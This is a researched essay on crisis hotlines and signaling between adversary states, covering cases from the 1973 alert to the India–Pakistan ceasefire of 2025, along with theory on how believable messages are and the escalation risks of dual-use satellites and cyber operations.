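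The answer was prompt but incomplete. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had given Israel a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire. If so, Brezhnev had good reason to doubt the answer, however quickly it arrived.

At 10 p.m. on 24 October the White House received another letter from Brezhnev. He proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together and said that if Nixon would not, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The copy of this letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), is among Kissinger's papers on his dealings with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Unlike the previous day's letter, it has no hotline marking, so it probably came through the embassy.

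Kissinger thought the Soviets were taking advantage of Watergate, the scandal that was destroying Nixon's presidency. He told a colleague that they saw "a cripple facing impeachment". Nixon later wrote that words were not making the point and that he needed "even the shock of a military alert". The United States put forces around the world on alert, including nuclear forces. Its written reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., according to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, more than seven hours after Brezhnev's letter arrived.

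Dobrynin had already heard about the alert on the radio. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1973), he judged that the White House was stirring up tension to distract from Israel's conduct and from Watergate. Each side attributed the other's behaviour to Nixon's troubles at home. Dobrynin wanted Moscow to publicly demand the reasons for the alert so that nobody would think it had given in.

Nixon explained himself over the hotline on 27 October. He quoted Brezhnev's letter and said that Washington had taken its serious words seriously. But *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* misquotes the letter, giving "act promptly" where Brezhnev had written of it being impossible to "act jointly". The error did no known harm, since the first UN troops were arriving by then. In *Brezhnev and Nixon*, Radchenko (2018) draws on newly declassified documents to argue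 that Moscow was managing the crisis badly rather than trying to undermine American influence. If he is right, there was a misunderstanding to clear up on the night of the 24th, and the hotline seems to have played no part in clearing it up.

### Half a day to reach anyone in Beijing

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew members aboard.

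Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing, tried to telephone the foreign ministry. "They weren't accepting any phone calls from us at that time," he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I*. It took him almost half a day to find someone to talk to, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) counts the U.S.-Chinese mid-air collision among the crises in which Beijing failed to respond. But Beijing's silence may not have been deliberate. The collision happened on a Sunday, when most government offices were closed. An American diplomat's oral history in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) describes an empty ministry and poor communication between Beijing and Hainan. Chinese diplomats may not have known enough to say anything useful. In Washington, President Bush's aides discussed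 calling Beijing on the leaders' hotline but decided it would be premature, according to a magazine report that Digital Journal reprinted.

Prueher ended the standoff with a letter on 11 April, after days of negotiation. In the *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001), the United States said it was "very sorry" once for the pilot's death and once for entering Chinese airspace and landing. China released the crew the next day. Washington could have learned sooner through a hotline call that the crew were safe, but a call could hardly have replaced the negotiations over an apology.

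### What Russia said over the line in Syria

The American and Russian militaries used the deconfliction line in Syria as part of their daily routine. Russia began bombing there in September 2015, when an American-led coalition was already fighting the Islamic State. The two defence ministries set up a 24-hour telephone link between an American air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian air base at Khmeimim in Syria.

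The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* uses this line as its example of a channel without agreed rules. According to the paper, Russia coordinated at first but later made ambiguous threats. In its account of the deadly clash that followed, Russia warned American forces to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. Russia misread the Americans and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

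The institute cites Weiss and Ng (2019), but *Collision Avoidance* describes the clash of 7 February 2018 quite differently from the institute. Around 500 fighters, including Syrian soldiers, militiamen and Russian mercenaries, attacked an outpost of American and Kurdish-led forces at a former Conoco plant in Deir ez-Zor province. The warnings over the line came from the Americans, and the Russian officers denied any connection with the attackers. CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, says the coalition had watched the force build up over the previous week and had reminded Russian officials by telephone who was at the outpost. After further calls, coalition officials approved air and artillery strikes that lasted more than three hours.

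In 2017 the Russian commander in Syria telephoned the Americans at night and gave them 48 hours to leave the base at al-Tanf. Robert Hamilton, the American colonel who later ran the coalition's ground deconfliction office, describes the call in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). A young Russian-speaking airman on night duty in Qatar had to interpret. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander, asked the Russian whether they were going to talk or fight, and said that if it was a fight he would hang up and tell his men to prepare. The Russian said he would rather talk, and no attack came.

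The institute seems to have conflated the two incidents, which affects the lesson it draws. The American warnings in 2018 were clear, but the Russian officers who received them disowned the force that was about to attack. Better rules about the wording of messages might have prevented the deaths if the problem had been that Russia misread an American answer.

Their reasons are still unclear. The mercenaries belonged to the Wagner Group, a private military company controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Weiss and Ng think he may not have coordinated the attack with local Russian commanders. They also mention intercepted messages in which he reportedly said a Russian minister had approved it. James Mattis, the American defence secretary, blamed the attack on Russia's lack of influence over the pro-government forces and said the line had not failed (Shafaq News' *Pentagon plays down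 Russian influence in Syria after clash with US-backed forces* (2018)).

The denials may even have limited the damage. They gave the Americans some reason to think they would not be bombing regular Russian troops, and Moscow was under less pressure to avenge attackers it had disowned. The Pentagon first put the dead at about 100, while Hamilton writes of hundreds. The Russian military did not respond. The American commander for the region later told Congress that nothing had changed on the line, according to Code and Dagger's *US, Russia Still Talking on De-Conflicting Line After Deadly Mercenary Debacle*.

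The line's record in the rest of the war was mixed. In June 2016 Russian aircraft bombed al-Tanf, and although American officers called at once, the planes came back 90 minutes later. In September 2016 coalition aircraft mistakenly bombed Syrian government troops, and the Americans stopped the attack when the Russians objected over the line. In June 2017 a call failed to stop an attack on the coalition's Syrian partners, and an American jet shot down a Syrian bomber a few hours later.

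In other cases Russia used the line to press its demands. It would say it was about to strike Islamic State fighters at a place where the Americans had troops or partners. The Americans would reply that their people were there, but the shells often landed just in front of them anyway. Hamilton believes Russia was trying to stop their advance. Several times Moscow announced it was suspending the line. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it did so in April 2017, after an American missile strike on a Syrian airfield. But Weiss and Ng found that nobody ever shut the line down, which suggests that both militaries wanted to keep it.

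### A stray missile and a ceasefire call

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres from the border. The missile had no warhead, and nobody was killed. India had a working hotline to Pakistan and could have explained that the launch was an accident, but no public evidence shows that it called. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on the evening of 10 March. India's defence ministry did not admit the launch until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not informed Pakistan immediately.

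India has never fully explained the delay. Before an officer can report an accident to an adversary, someone has to establish what happened and someone senior has to agree to admit it. The delay did no serious harm because the two countries were not fighting and a single missile did not look like an attack. A similar delay might have done serious harm in May 2025, when they were fighting.

That month India and Pakistan fought what Bunn calls the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. India struck on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said that he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart soon afterwards to explain the strikes, but that Pakistan turned him down and told him to expect a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman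 gave a similar account, saying that Pakistan would talk only after it had retaliated.

Pakistan carried out its main retaliation early on 10 May. At 12:37 p.m. Indian time that day, its embassy in New Delhi asked the Indian foreign ministry to arrange a call between the two generals. The ministry said the Pakistanis had at first been unable to connect the hotline for technical reasons. The generals spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. Both sides reported violations that night, but the fighting then died down, and the two men spoke again on 12 May.

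India says the two armies agreed the ceasefire between themselves. President Trump announced it before either government did and took credit for it, and his vice-president and secretary of state had been telephoning both sides. American pressure may well have helped bring about the generals' call. But someone still had to set an exact hour and pass it to the units that were firing, and the two generals could do that. They already spoke to each other routinely, which must have made it easier.

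During an earlier crisis in 2019, India's prime minister did not take a call from Pakistan's prime minister, mainly for domestic political reasons, according to *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline* (2021). A general can usually answer a call less conspicuously than an elected leader can.

### The balloon call and China's objections to hotlines

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed its territory. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence telephone link, but Wei refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Freeman and McFarland write that American officials had thought the link existed for just this kind of incident. The refusal did not lead to fighting, but it left the two defence chiefs out of contact.

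The same link worked in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his counterpart that Trump would not. Freeman and McFarland think the difference lay in what China considered a crisis. China wanted reassurance in 2020 because it thought an American attack might be imminent, but in 2023 it faced only embarrassment and American anger.

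In August 2023, China submitted a working paper on nuclear risk reduction to a meeting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the paper supports better communication only after broader security conditions improve, which the institute sees as a way to stall. Beijing, however, believes that talking about hotlines distracts from the root cause of the danger, which it says is that Washington does not accept the legitimacy of China's political system or respect what China calls its core interests.

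Chinese leaders worry that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to take risks near China. They see crisis lines as seat belts for speeding drivers, a comparison that gave Freeman and McFarland's article its title. An agreed procedure for handling collisions would also imply that China accepts American ships and aircraft operating there, when it wants those operations to stop.

American scholars take the seat-belt argument seriously. An article in War on the Rocks traces it to Thomas Schelling, who also proposed a hotline in 1958. Schelling argued that states often deter each other with a "threat that leaves something to chance", meaning a confrontation that neither can fully control. If crisis lines make a confrontation easier to control, a state may be more willing to risk one. The weaker side may lose the most, because it relied on the stronger side's fear of an accident.

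The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that silence has restrained the Americans. The EP-3 was flying off the Chinese coast in 2001, even though the two countries didn't agree on the defence link until seven years later. The speaker of the House went ahead with her visit to Taiwan in 2022, when neither Austin nor Milley could reach their Chinese counterparts. Silence may still have made the Americans somewhat more cautious in ways that outsiders can't see.

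Patricia Kim, a China specialist then at the US Institute of Peace, told The Washington Times (2020) that crisis lines "are needed most when bilateral relations are poor", since that is when misperception is most likely. Waiting for relations to improve before setting up a line therefore leaves both countries without one when they most need it. China could reply that a line cannot resolve the dispute that makes relations poor, though the line between Washington and Moscow has the same limit.

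Chinese scholars also point to the imbalance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal militarily, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing gives higher priority to building up its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, than to reassuring others. History may matter as well. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, the political scientist Todd Sechser says that Washington and Moscow learned the value of crisis communication by living through nuclear danger together. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable experience.

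Some of the silence comes from the Chinese system itself, in which information mostly flows downward and officials below the top have little authority to decide anything. An officer who spoke to the Americans on his own could face charges of foreign influence. So nobody wants to pick up the telephone until the leadership has agreed on a position, which Freeman and McFarland say can take days or longer. They add that Chinese strategists see crises partly as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give some of that away. Washington can't tell whether a silent general has no instructions or is under orders to keep the Americans guessing.

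### Why governments threaten over a hotline

Some threats are a legitimate use of a hotline, because a private threat can prevent a war if it shows the other side where to stop. In June 1967, Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson how much Syria mattered to Moscow. Because the message was private, Johnson could respond without seeming to give in. The United States has also used a crisis line to warn Russia about its interference in the 2016 US election.

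The Russian conduct that Hamilton describes in Syria is harder to defend. Commanders deliberately created dangerous situations to make the Americans talk, schedule a meeting or redraw a boundary. The night before one meeting about who would hold which bank of the Euphrates, Russian and Syrian government forces crossed the river. The next day's agreement let them keep a small zone on the far side. The coalition therefore rewarded the risk-taking by negotiating, though it could hardly have refused to talk to armed men a few kilometres from its own troops.

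Such threats also affect the next call. The American officers who took the calls were often unsure whether a warning about a coming strike was a courtesy, a mistake or pressure. After the al-Tanf call, Townsend set up his own deconfliction office so that he would have an interpreter in the room and could mute the telephone to discuss what the caller meant. Hamilton, whom the army sent to run the office, concluded that the Russians would stop when they saw that the United States had a clear interest and was ready to defend it. His best example is al-Tanf, where Townsend made clear in a few sentences that he was ready to fight.

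### Too few crises to count

None of these seven crises led to nuclear war, but that is only weak evidence that hotlines work. Suppose each crisis had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in nuclear war without a hotline. The chance of all seven ending without nuclear war would be about 70 per cent. If good communication over a hotline had halved the risk in each crisis, that chance would be about 84 per cent. The outcome is therefore only slightly more likely if hotlines work very well than if they do nothing. The 1 in 20 figure is invented, but a smaller one would bring the two percentages even closer together.

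The crises also differ too much to compare success rates. Governments use hotlines when a crisis is already going badly, so crises with many hotline messages may look worse than those with few, even if the messages helped. Looking for a decision that a message changed is more useful. The halted air strike of September 2016 is a good example, since the bombing stopped after the Russians called. The ceasefire call of 2025 is another, though the decision to stop may have come before it. For the *Liberty* message, the only evidence is Thompson's account of the impression it made in Moscow.

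Successes are probably harder to find than failures, because a call that keeps two aircraft apart leaves nothing to report, while a minister who refuses a call prompts the other side to complain to the press, as the Pentagon did in 2023. In Syria the two militaries agreed to keep the substance of their conversations private, so the known incidents are a small and unrepresentative part of several years of calls. Milley's 2020 call became public only through a book the following year.

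In 1968 *Reader's Digest* reported, from interviews with participants, that the leaders had used the hotline five times during the Six-Day War, the best-known case, according to JTA's *Reader's Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* (1968). The files later showed 20 messages. Most of what is known about 1967 and 1973 comes from American archives, which show what Washington meant by its messages but much less about how Moscow interpreted them. Dobrynin's journal entry about the 1973 alert appeared online in English only in January 2024, more than fifty years later. China, India and Pakistan have released nothing comparable about their calls.

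## What makes a message from an adversary believable?

A government that is about to attack has good reason to send the same reassuring message as one that is not. The political scientist Kai Quek states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that people cannot credibly reveal private information if others know they would gain by bluffing. Most hotline messages are what scholars call cheap talk, because a liar can send them as easily as an honest sender can.

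Much of the theory of how states make their messages believable to adversaries comes from Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of a hotline, and from Robert Jervis and James Fearon, two political scientists who built on his work.

### Talk, moves and indices

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) pointed out that honest states also have trouble being believed. Americans could not know how badly the Russians would dislike a war that destroyed both countries, partly because the Russians were secretive, but also because they might have no way to prove the truth even if they desperately wanted Washington to know it. Schelling compared this to a prisoner under torture who cannot prove that he does not know the secrets his captors want.

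His answer was that talk is no substitute for moves. A move changes the situation because the sender loses something, takes on a risk or gives up a later choice. This is an ancient idea. Enemies used to exchange hostages and marry their children to each other, and a king whose son lived at the enemy's court had an obvious reason to keep the peace.

Jervis made a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), borrowing from Schelling and the sociologist Erving Goffman. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which a state can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of what the state is to be faked easily. (The usual meaning of "signal" is broader and covers acts as well as words.) A diplomatic note is a signal, while the number of missile submarines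 in port is closer to an index, at least until the state realises that they are being counted and can change the number to mislead.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal by when the sender incurs the cost. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because the money is spent whatever happens next. A leader who makes a public threat ties his own hands, because voters or colleagues will punish him only if he backs down. Fearon called these penalties audience costs. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Real acts often combine the two, since mobilising troops is expensive and sending them home is embarrassing.

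Tying hands is dangerous in a nuclear crisis because a leader who has raised the penalty for backing down may be unable to back down. The extreme case would be a nuclear response that no human could call off. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ask how dangerous it would be to tie hands with automated nuclear systems.

Most of this work is about threats, but the same logic applies to reassurance, which a crisis channel often has to carry. When Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, he gave up things that a leader only trying to lull the Americans would have wanted to keep. Threats need reassurance too, because a state has little reason to give in if it expects punishment anyway. But the forces that make a threat believable can make the promise of restraint harder to believe. In *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence*, Brailovska (2026) interviewed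 the political scientist Reid Pauly, whose 2025 book on coercion is partly about this problem, which he calls the assurance dilemma.

### One warning and several possible answers

Some illustrative figures show how much a message can do. Suppose that in a tense week the leaders of state A think there is a 10 per cent chance that state B is about to attack. Their sensors then give a warning that is ten times as likely if B is attacking than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of an attack by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a 53 per cent chance.

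B then sends a reassuring message. If an innocent state would send it 95 per cent of the time and an attacker 40 per cent, the odds of an attack are multiplied by 40/95, and the chance of attack falls from 53 to 32 per cent. The table gives this result and some alternatives, each starting from 53 per cent.

| What A receives after the warning | How likely if B is innocent | How likely if B is attacking | Chance of attack afterwards |
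|---|---|---|---|
| A reassuring message | 95% | 40% | 32% |
| The same message, when forgery or deceit is easy | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A visible stand-down instead of a message | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| No message, on a line that A knows is working | 5% | 60% | 93% |

The message helps, but it leaves A's leaders three times as worried as they were before the warning. For the message alone to bring their estimate back to 10 per cent, attackers would have to send it less than a tenth of the time. The 40 per cent figure for attackers can also change. If B's leaders learn that certain words reassure A, they will send those words before an attack, and the figure will climb towards the 90 per cent in the second row.

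Authentication solves only part of this problem, because it proves which office sent a message but not whether the message is true. It can stop an outsider, or a rogue commander on B's side, from sending reassurances in the name of B's president. In the example, that could lower the figure from 51 to 32 per cent. Authentication cannot lower it further, because a president who is planning an attack can authenticate a lie.

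The stand-down is much more convincing, for the reason Schelling gave. If B sends its mobile launchers back to their garrisons, the launchers are easier to hit and slower to strike. An attacker would rarely accept that, and some innocent states would not either, which is why the table has 80 per cent and not 95. A stand-down also takes hours, so it could calm a crisis that lasts for days but would be no use during a missile's half-hour flight.

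Adding the message to the stand-down would lower the chance from 6 to about 3 per cent if the two were independent pieces of evidence. They probably aren't, since an attacker who staged a stand-down would surely send the message too. The better reason for pairing words with acts is that the other side then knows where to look and what it is seeing. In June 1967 Johnson told Kosygin why American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*, which let the Soviets compare his explanation with what the aircraft then did.

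The last row is the most alarming because, if innocent states nearly always send reassurance, silence suggests guilt. This is a good reason for the hourly test messages between Washington and Moscow, which let each side tell a broken line from a refusal to speak. Silence is less alarming from a state that often refuses calls, as Beijing does, but such a state has also given up an easy way to show that it is innocent. If an innocent state stays silent half the time and an attacker 60 per cent of the time, silence raises the chance of attack only from 53 to 57 per cent.

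### Why private words may still inform

Fearon's account implies that a private message is the weakest signal, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and voters don't hear it. Several scholars think private messages are more believable than that.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) models bargaining in which a threat can damage a whole relationship, not just the talks on one issue. A state that cares little about the issue will not want to take that risk for a bluff, so the threat is informative even though it is only words. In Trager's historical case, from 1876, Russia wanted to know whether Germany would stay out of a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Germany privately told Russia that it would not let Austria-Hungary be crushed. Russia had reason to believe this answer because giving it put Russia's friendship with Germany at risk.

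A third state can also make a credible statement of support through words alone. In Trager (2024), *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, the credibility comes from the statement's effect on the "protégé", the weaker state that receives the support. A protégé that feels protected may behave more boldly, so a third state that does not mean to fight has a reason to keep quiet. This mechanism works only if the protégé hears the statement. If Kosygin told Johnson over the hotline how much Syria mattered to Moscow but told the Syrians nothing, the mechanism would not have made him more believable.

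Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, offer a more practical reason, which is that public statements are noisy because they have many audiences. In November 1969 Nixon aimed a speech about the Vietnam War at the American public, and the North Vietnamese took it as a trick to undermine the secret peace talks. A private letter has one intended reader, and Kennedy told Khrushchev in October 1961 that their letters could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate". Katagiri and Min also mention work by others on reputation, in which leaders avoid lying in private because they want the other side to believe them next time.

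These arguments explain threats better than reassurance. A false reassurance does no damage to relations until the other side discovers it, and a state about to launch a nuclear attack will not care much about its reputation for honesty. Trager's mechanism also requires a relationship worth preserving, so a private threat puts little at risk between governments that have already broken off most contact. Private messages should therefore be most informative between states that still want something from each other, and in crises where both would rather avoid war. Many crises meet these conditions, but a leader reading a warning of attack can't be sure that his does.

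In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling recommended speaking to a serious audience and letting the adversary overhear. *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (Isegoria, 2026) draws on this passage. A defence minister who explains his plans to the committee that funds them has less reason to shape his words for foreigners, and more to lose if the committee catches him in a lie. This doesn't really contradict Katagiri and Min, because many more public statements are addressed to nobody in particular than to people who can check them.

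Critics have also questioned Fearon's premise that audiences punish leaders who back down, as well as the evidence for it. Whether audiences do so may vary from leader to leader. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) argues that individual leaders and public attitudes affect credibility, especially in democracies. An adversary would then find it difficult to judge whether a president has really tied his hands, because that requires understanding the president's voters.

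### What the White House noticed about Berlin

Katagiri and Min tested their ranking on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. West Berlin was an enclave deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev twice issued ultimatums that threatened Western access to it. They collected more than 18,000 documents. The private statements came from 3,977 State Department records, mostly telegrams from American diplomats reporting what Soviet officials had told them. The public statements came from 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases. Another 3,726 White House documents recorded how American leaders interpreted all this.

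A search of the *New York Times* found 91 hostile acts. In 81 of them, the other side stopped or detained military convoys and transports. The rest included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests.

Nobody could read all the documents consistently, so the researchers split them into 300-word passages and classified about 1,900 by hand, according to whether each showed that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on these passages and used it to classify the rest. They compared the weekly counts to see whether White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve became more common when there were more hostile acts, private threats or public threats.

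Acts had the largest effect. Katagiri and Min give these long-run figures, in their draft of April 2018, for models that count only statements by senior officials:

| One additional | Change in White House documents that saw Soviet resolve |
|---|---|
| Hostile act | 12 to 15% more |
| Private threat | 5 to 8% more |
| Public threat | 2 to 3% more, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

All of these effects are small. The White House produced about two and a half such documents in an average week, so even a hostile act added less than half a document. Attention was also scarce, and the National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of its 172 meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death.

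Public statements also varied more than private ones, with a variance of 0.029 against 0.019 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a clear willingness to use force. Private statements were more threatening on average. Someone who followed only Soviet broadcasts would have had a vaguer and somewhat milder picture than the ambassador in Moscow.

This is the best quantitative evidence on the question, and it supports the idea that a private channel is worth having. But the researchers infer influence from timing, which can mislead. If a convoy was stuck at a checkpoint, the White House had to write about Soviet behaviour that week, whether or not anyone had changed their mind about Soviet intentions. The private statements may also be less noisy partly because American diplomats reported only the remarks they thought were worth a telegram. And the most dangerous months, June to November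 1961, contain too few weeks to test the effects separately.

The largest gap for crisis communication is that Katagiri and Min measured threats. Their results show what made Americans think the Soviets were willing to fight, whereas a hotline message usually has to reassure the other side. The Berlin files do not test whether acts are also more convincing than words for reassurance, although that is a natural guess and the worked example assumes it.

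### Visible acts can be misread too

*Louder Than Words*, a comparison of crises in the journal *Political Communication*, reports findings similar to the Berlin study's. Negotiation alone often failed, and governments did better when they also deployed forces or held exercises near the scene, either beforehand or during the talks. Both studies are evidence about how governments get their way. A deployment that strengthens a demand can also look like preparation for an attack.

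The American alert of October 1973 was costly and hard to miss, and Moscow still misread it. According to Katagiri and Min, many Soviet leaders shared Dobrynin's suspicion about Watergate, and others underestimated how serious the alert was. They describe a crisis in which public signals failed until private messages cleared things up. They also say Brezhnev threatened in public to act alone, but the words that alarmed the White House were in a private letter. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that private messages are more believable. It is not much better as evidence for public acts, since Moscow could tell from the alert that Washington was serious but not what it was serious about.

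Observers also judge signals differently. Yarhi-Milo compared how American leaders and intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions, and proposed a "selective attention thesis", in which the signals that matter depend on the observer. Some theorists instead expect observers to infer an adversary's aims from telling actions, such as a withdrawal from a foreign war. If Yarhi-Milo is right, a personal letter might convince a president but not his intelligence chief, and a stand-down might do the opposite, which is another reason to use both.

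Receivers do not always take a signal as its sender meant it. Katagiri and Min's evidence for this includes Quek's experimental work on "sender-receiver gaps" (2016). A costly signal persuades only if the receiver sees the cost and recognises it as one. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) rejects Schelling's whole approach to bargaining as an example of an American habit of substituting technical fixes and military power for political insight. That seems too harsh on Schelling, who warned that a British officer might have no idea what would deter a rebel in Kenya. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who calculates how costly a signal is without asking how the adversary will interpret it.

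### Empty signals and imagined ones

A sender can imitate a costly signal but leave out the verifiable support that makes it believable. In *Phantom Signaling*, Nelson (2026) applies the title phrase to governments that invoke secret intelligence to show resolve or reassure allies but never substantiate it. Her three American cases are the dispute over Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the accusation that China had carried out low-yield nuclear tests, and Iran's nuclear programme. In each, she writes, officials cited classified assessments but offered little public evidence, did not define what would count as a violation and left the consequences unclear.

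Nelson thinks the problem is getting worse because fewer treaties are in force. Treaties set thresholds and procedures for checking compliance, so a government did not have to rely on its word alone. Now more depends on reputation. Her argument also applies to hotlines. "Our satellites show that the launch was not ours" is useful to Moscow only if Moscow can check it or has found such statements to be true in the past. Nelson has three cases and does not compare them with disputes in which officials published their evidence, so how much phantom signals have damaged Washington's credibility is still a matter of judgement.

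The opposite mistake is to perceive a signal nobody sent, as Kennedy's advisers did when they blamed the Kremlin for the U-2 shot down over Cuba. Outsiders make this mistake too. After the India–Pakistan ceasefire of May 2025, President Trump said "it could have been a bad nuclear war". But Indian and Pakistani analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. Trump may have meant only that the fighting could have escalated. If he did think there had been a threat, the most powerful mediator in the crisis was responding to a signal that neither adversary had sent or perceived.

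The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is to tell which words are meant as threats. The Carnegie paper describes the war's menacing nuclear rhetoric as new and confusing to people who grew up after the Cold War. Some commentators think that Russia was bluffing and that its rhetoric deterred the West from helping Ukraine win, while others fear that the West could blunder into a nuclear war by ignoring it. Reif (2026) writes in *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War* that Russia has used its arsenal to keep the West from intervening, to limit aid to Kyiv and to press Ukraine to capitulate. Because so many statements serve different purposes, a reader can easily mistake a remark meant for Russian television for a threat, or miss a threat that Moscow intends.

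A crisis channel lets a government ask what an adversary's act meant before deciding how to respond. The receiver has to ask first, because a government that has sent no signal does not know there is anything to deny. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers had no quick way to ask.

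## How do dual-use satellites and cyber operations blur intentions?

In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia. It was apparently targeting the aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the strategic bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, points out that Moscow then had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to damage Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments were involved. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, but officials did not.

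Burning bombers are clear evidence of an attack, but when a satellite stops transmitting or a strange program turns up on a military network, the owner may not know whether there has been an attack at all.

### Satellites with two jobs

Many of the satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack, or carry the president's orders, also help its forces fight conventional wars. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, traces this overlap to the 1991 Gulf War, when American commanders used strategic systems to aim conventional weapons. The United States later stopped using several communication systems that served only nuclear forces, and its Milstar satellites and their successors took on both nuclear and conventional traffic.

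Péczeli and Bahney, writing for the research company NSI (2021), note that nuclear and conventional systems already stood side by side in the Cold War. The overlap is now greater, and conventional weapons have become much better at reaching the shared systems.

In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the main danger an "incidental attack", in which one side strikes a dual-use system to hamper the other's conventional operations and damages its nuclear command system as a by-product. He gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons have improved. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely more on dual-use systems. Savings since the Cold War have left the American nuclear command system with fewer back-ups. All three militaries are also developing plans to attack an enemy's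 command systems in a conventional war.

A new weapon on one side can also turn the other side's satellites into targets, even if the satellites themselves do not change. Boost-glide weapons ride up on a rocket and then glide towards their targets. Missile-warning radars can barely detect them, but early-warning satellites can detect the launch. Acton writes that if the United States deployed conventional boost-glide weapons, Russia's warning satellites would gain a role in conventional defence, and Washington would have a new reason to attack them.

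In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton described three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The victim may fear for its nuclear forces and use them before it loses them, the old problem of crisis instability. It may mistake the strike for the first step of a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it may accept that the attacker's aims are conventional but worry that it is losing the sensors it would need to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. It may then be tempted to act while it can still limit that damage, a period Acton calls the "damage-limitation window".

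A hotline message helps much more with misinterpreted warning than with a closing window. If Beijing truthfully explains that it blinded a satellite only to get conventional missiles past American defences, Washington may believe the explanation but still be unable to use the satellite.

In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they firmly believe that escalation would be deliberate. People who believe this will look for intent behind every attack and could mistake an incidental one for a deliberate one.

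### Breaking in to read or to destroy

According to Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, states have reasons to break into an adversary's nuclear command networks in peacetime, to gather intelligence, and in wartime, to disable its weapons. In both cases, the intruder first finds a flaw, installs hidden code and keeps a way back in. This access may let it copy messages or delete them. A defender who finds the code learns that somebody has access, but usually can't tell what the intruder's orders are, let alone what they will be later. The intruder may even be seeking reassurance that no attack is coming, though the defender would be foolish to count on that.

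Lindsay also stresses how hard it is to break into such networks remotely and secretly keep control of them. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the harm an intruder could do depends on how the network is structured. American warning data once came from a few satellites, so losing one was serious. Today many sensors feed a few processing centres. Attacking a single sensor achieves little, but a centre that handles both nuclear and conventional data is a tempting target even in a limited war. Schneider thinks the most dangerous intrusion would leave the centre running and feed it false data, because operators who discovered one false reading might stop trusting the true ones.

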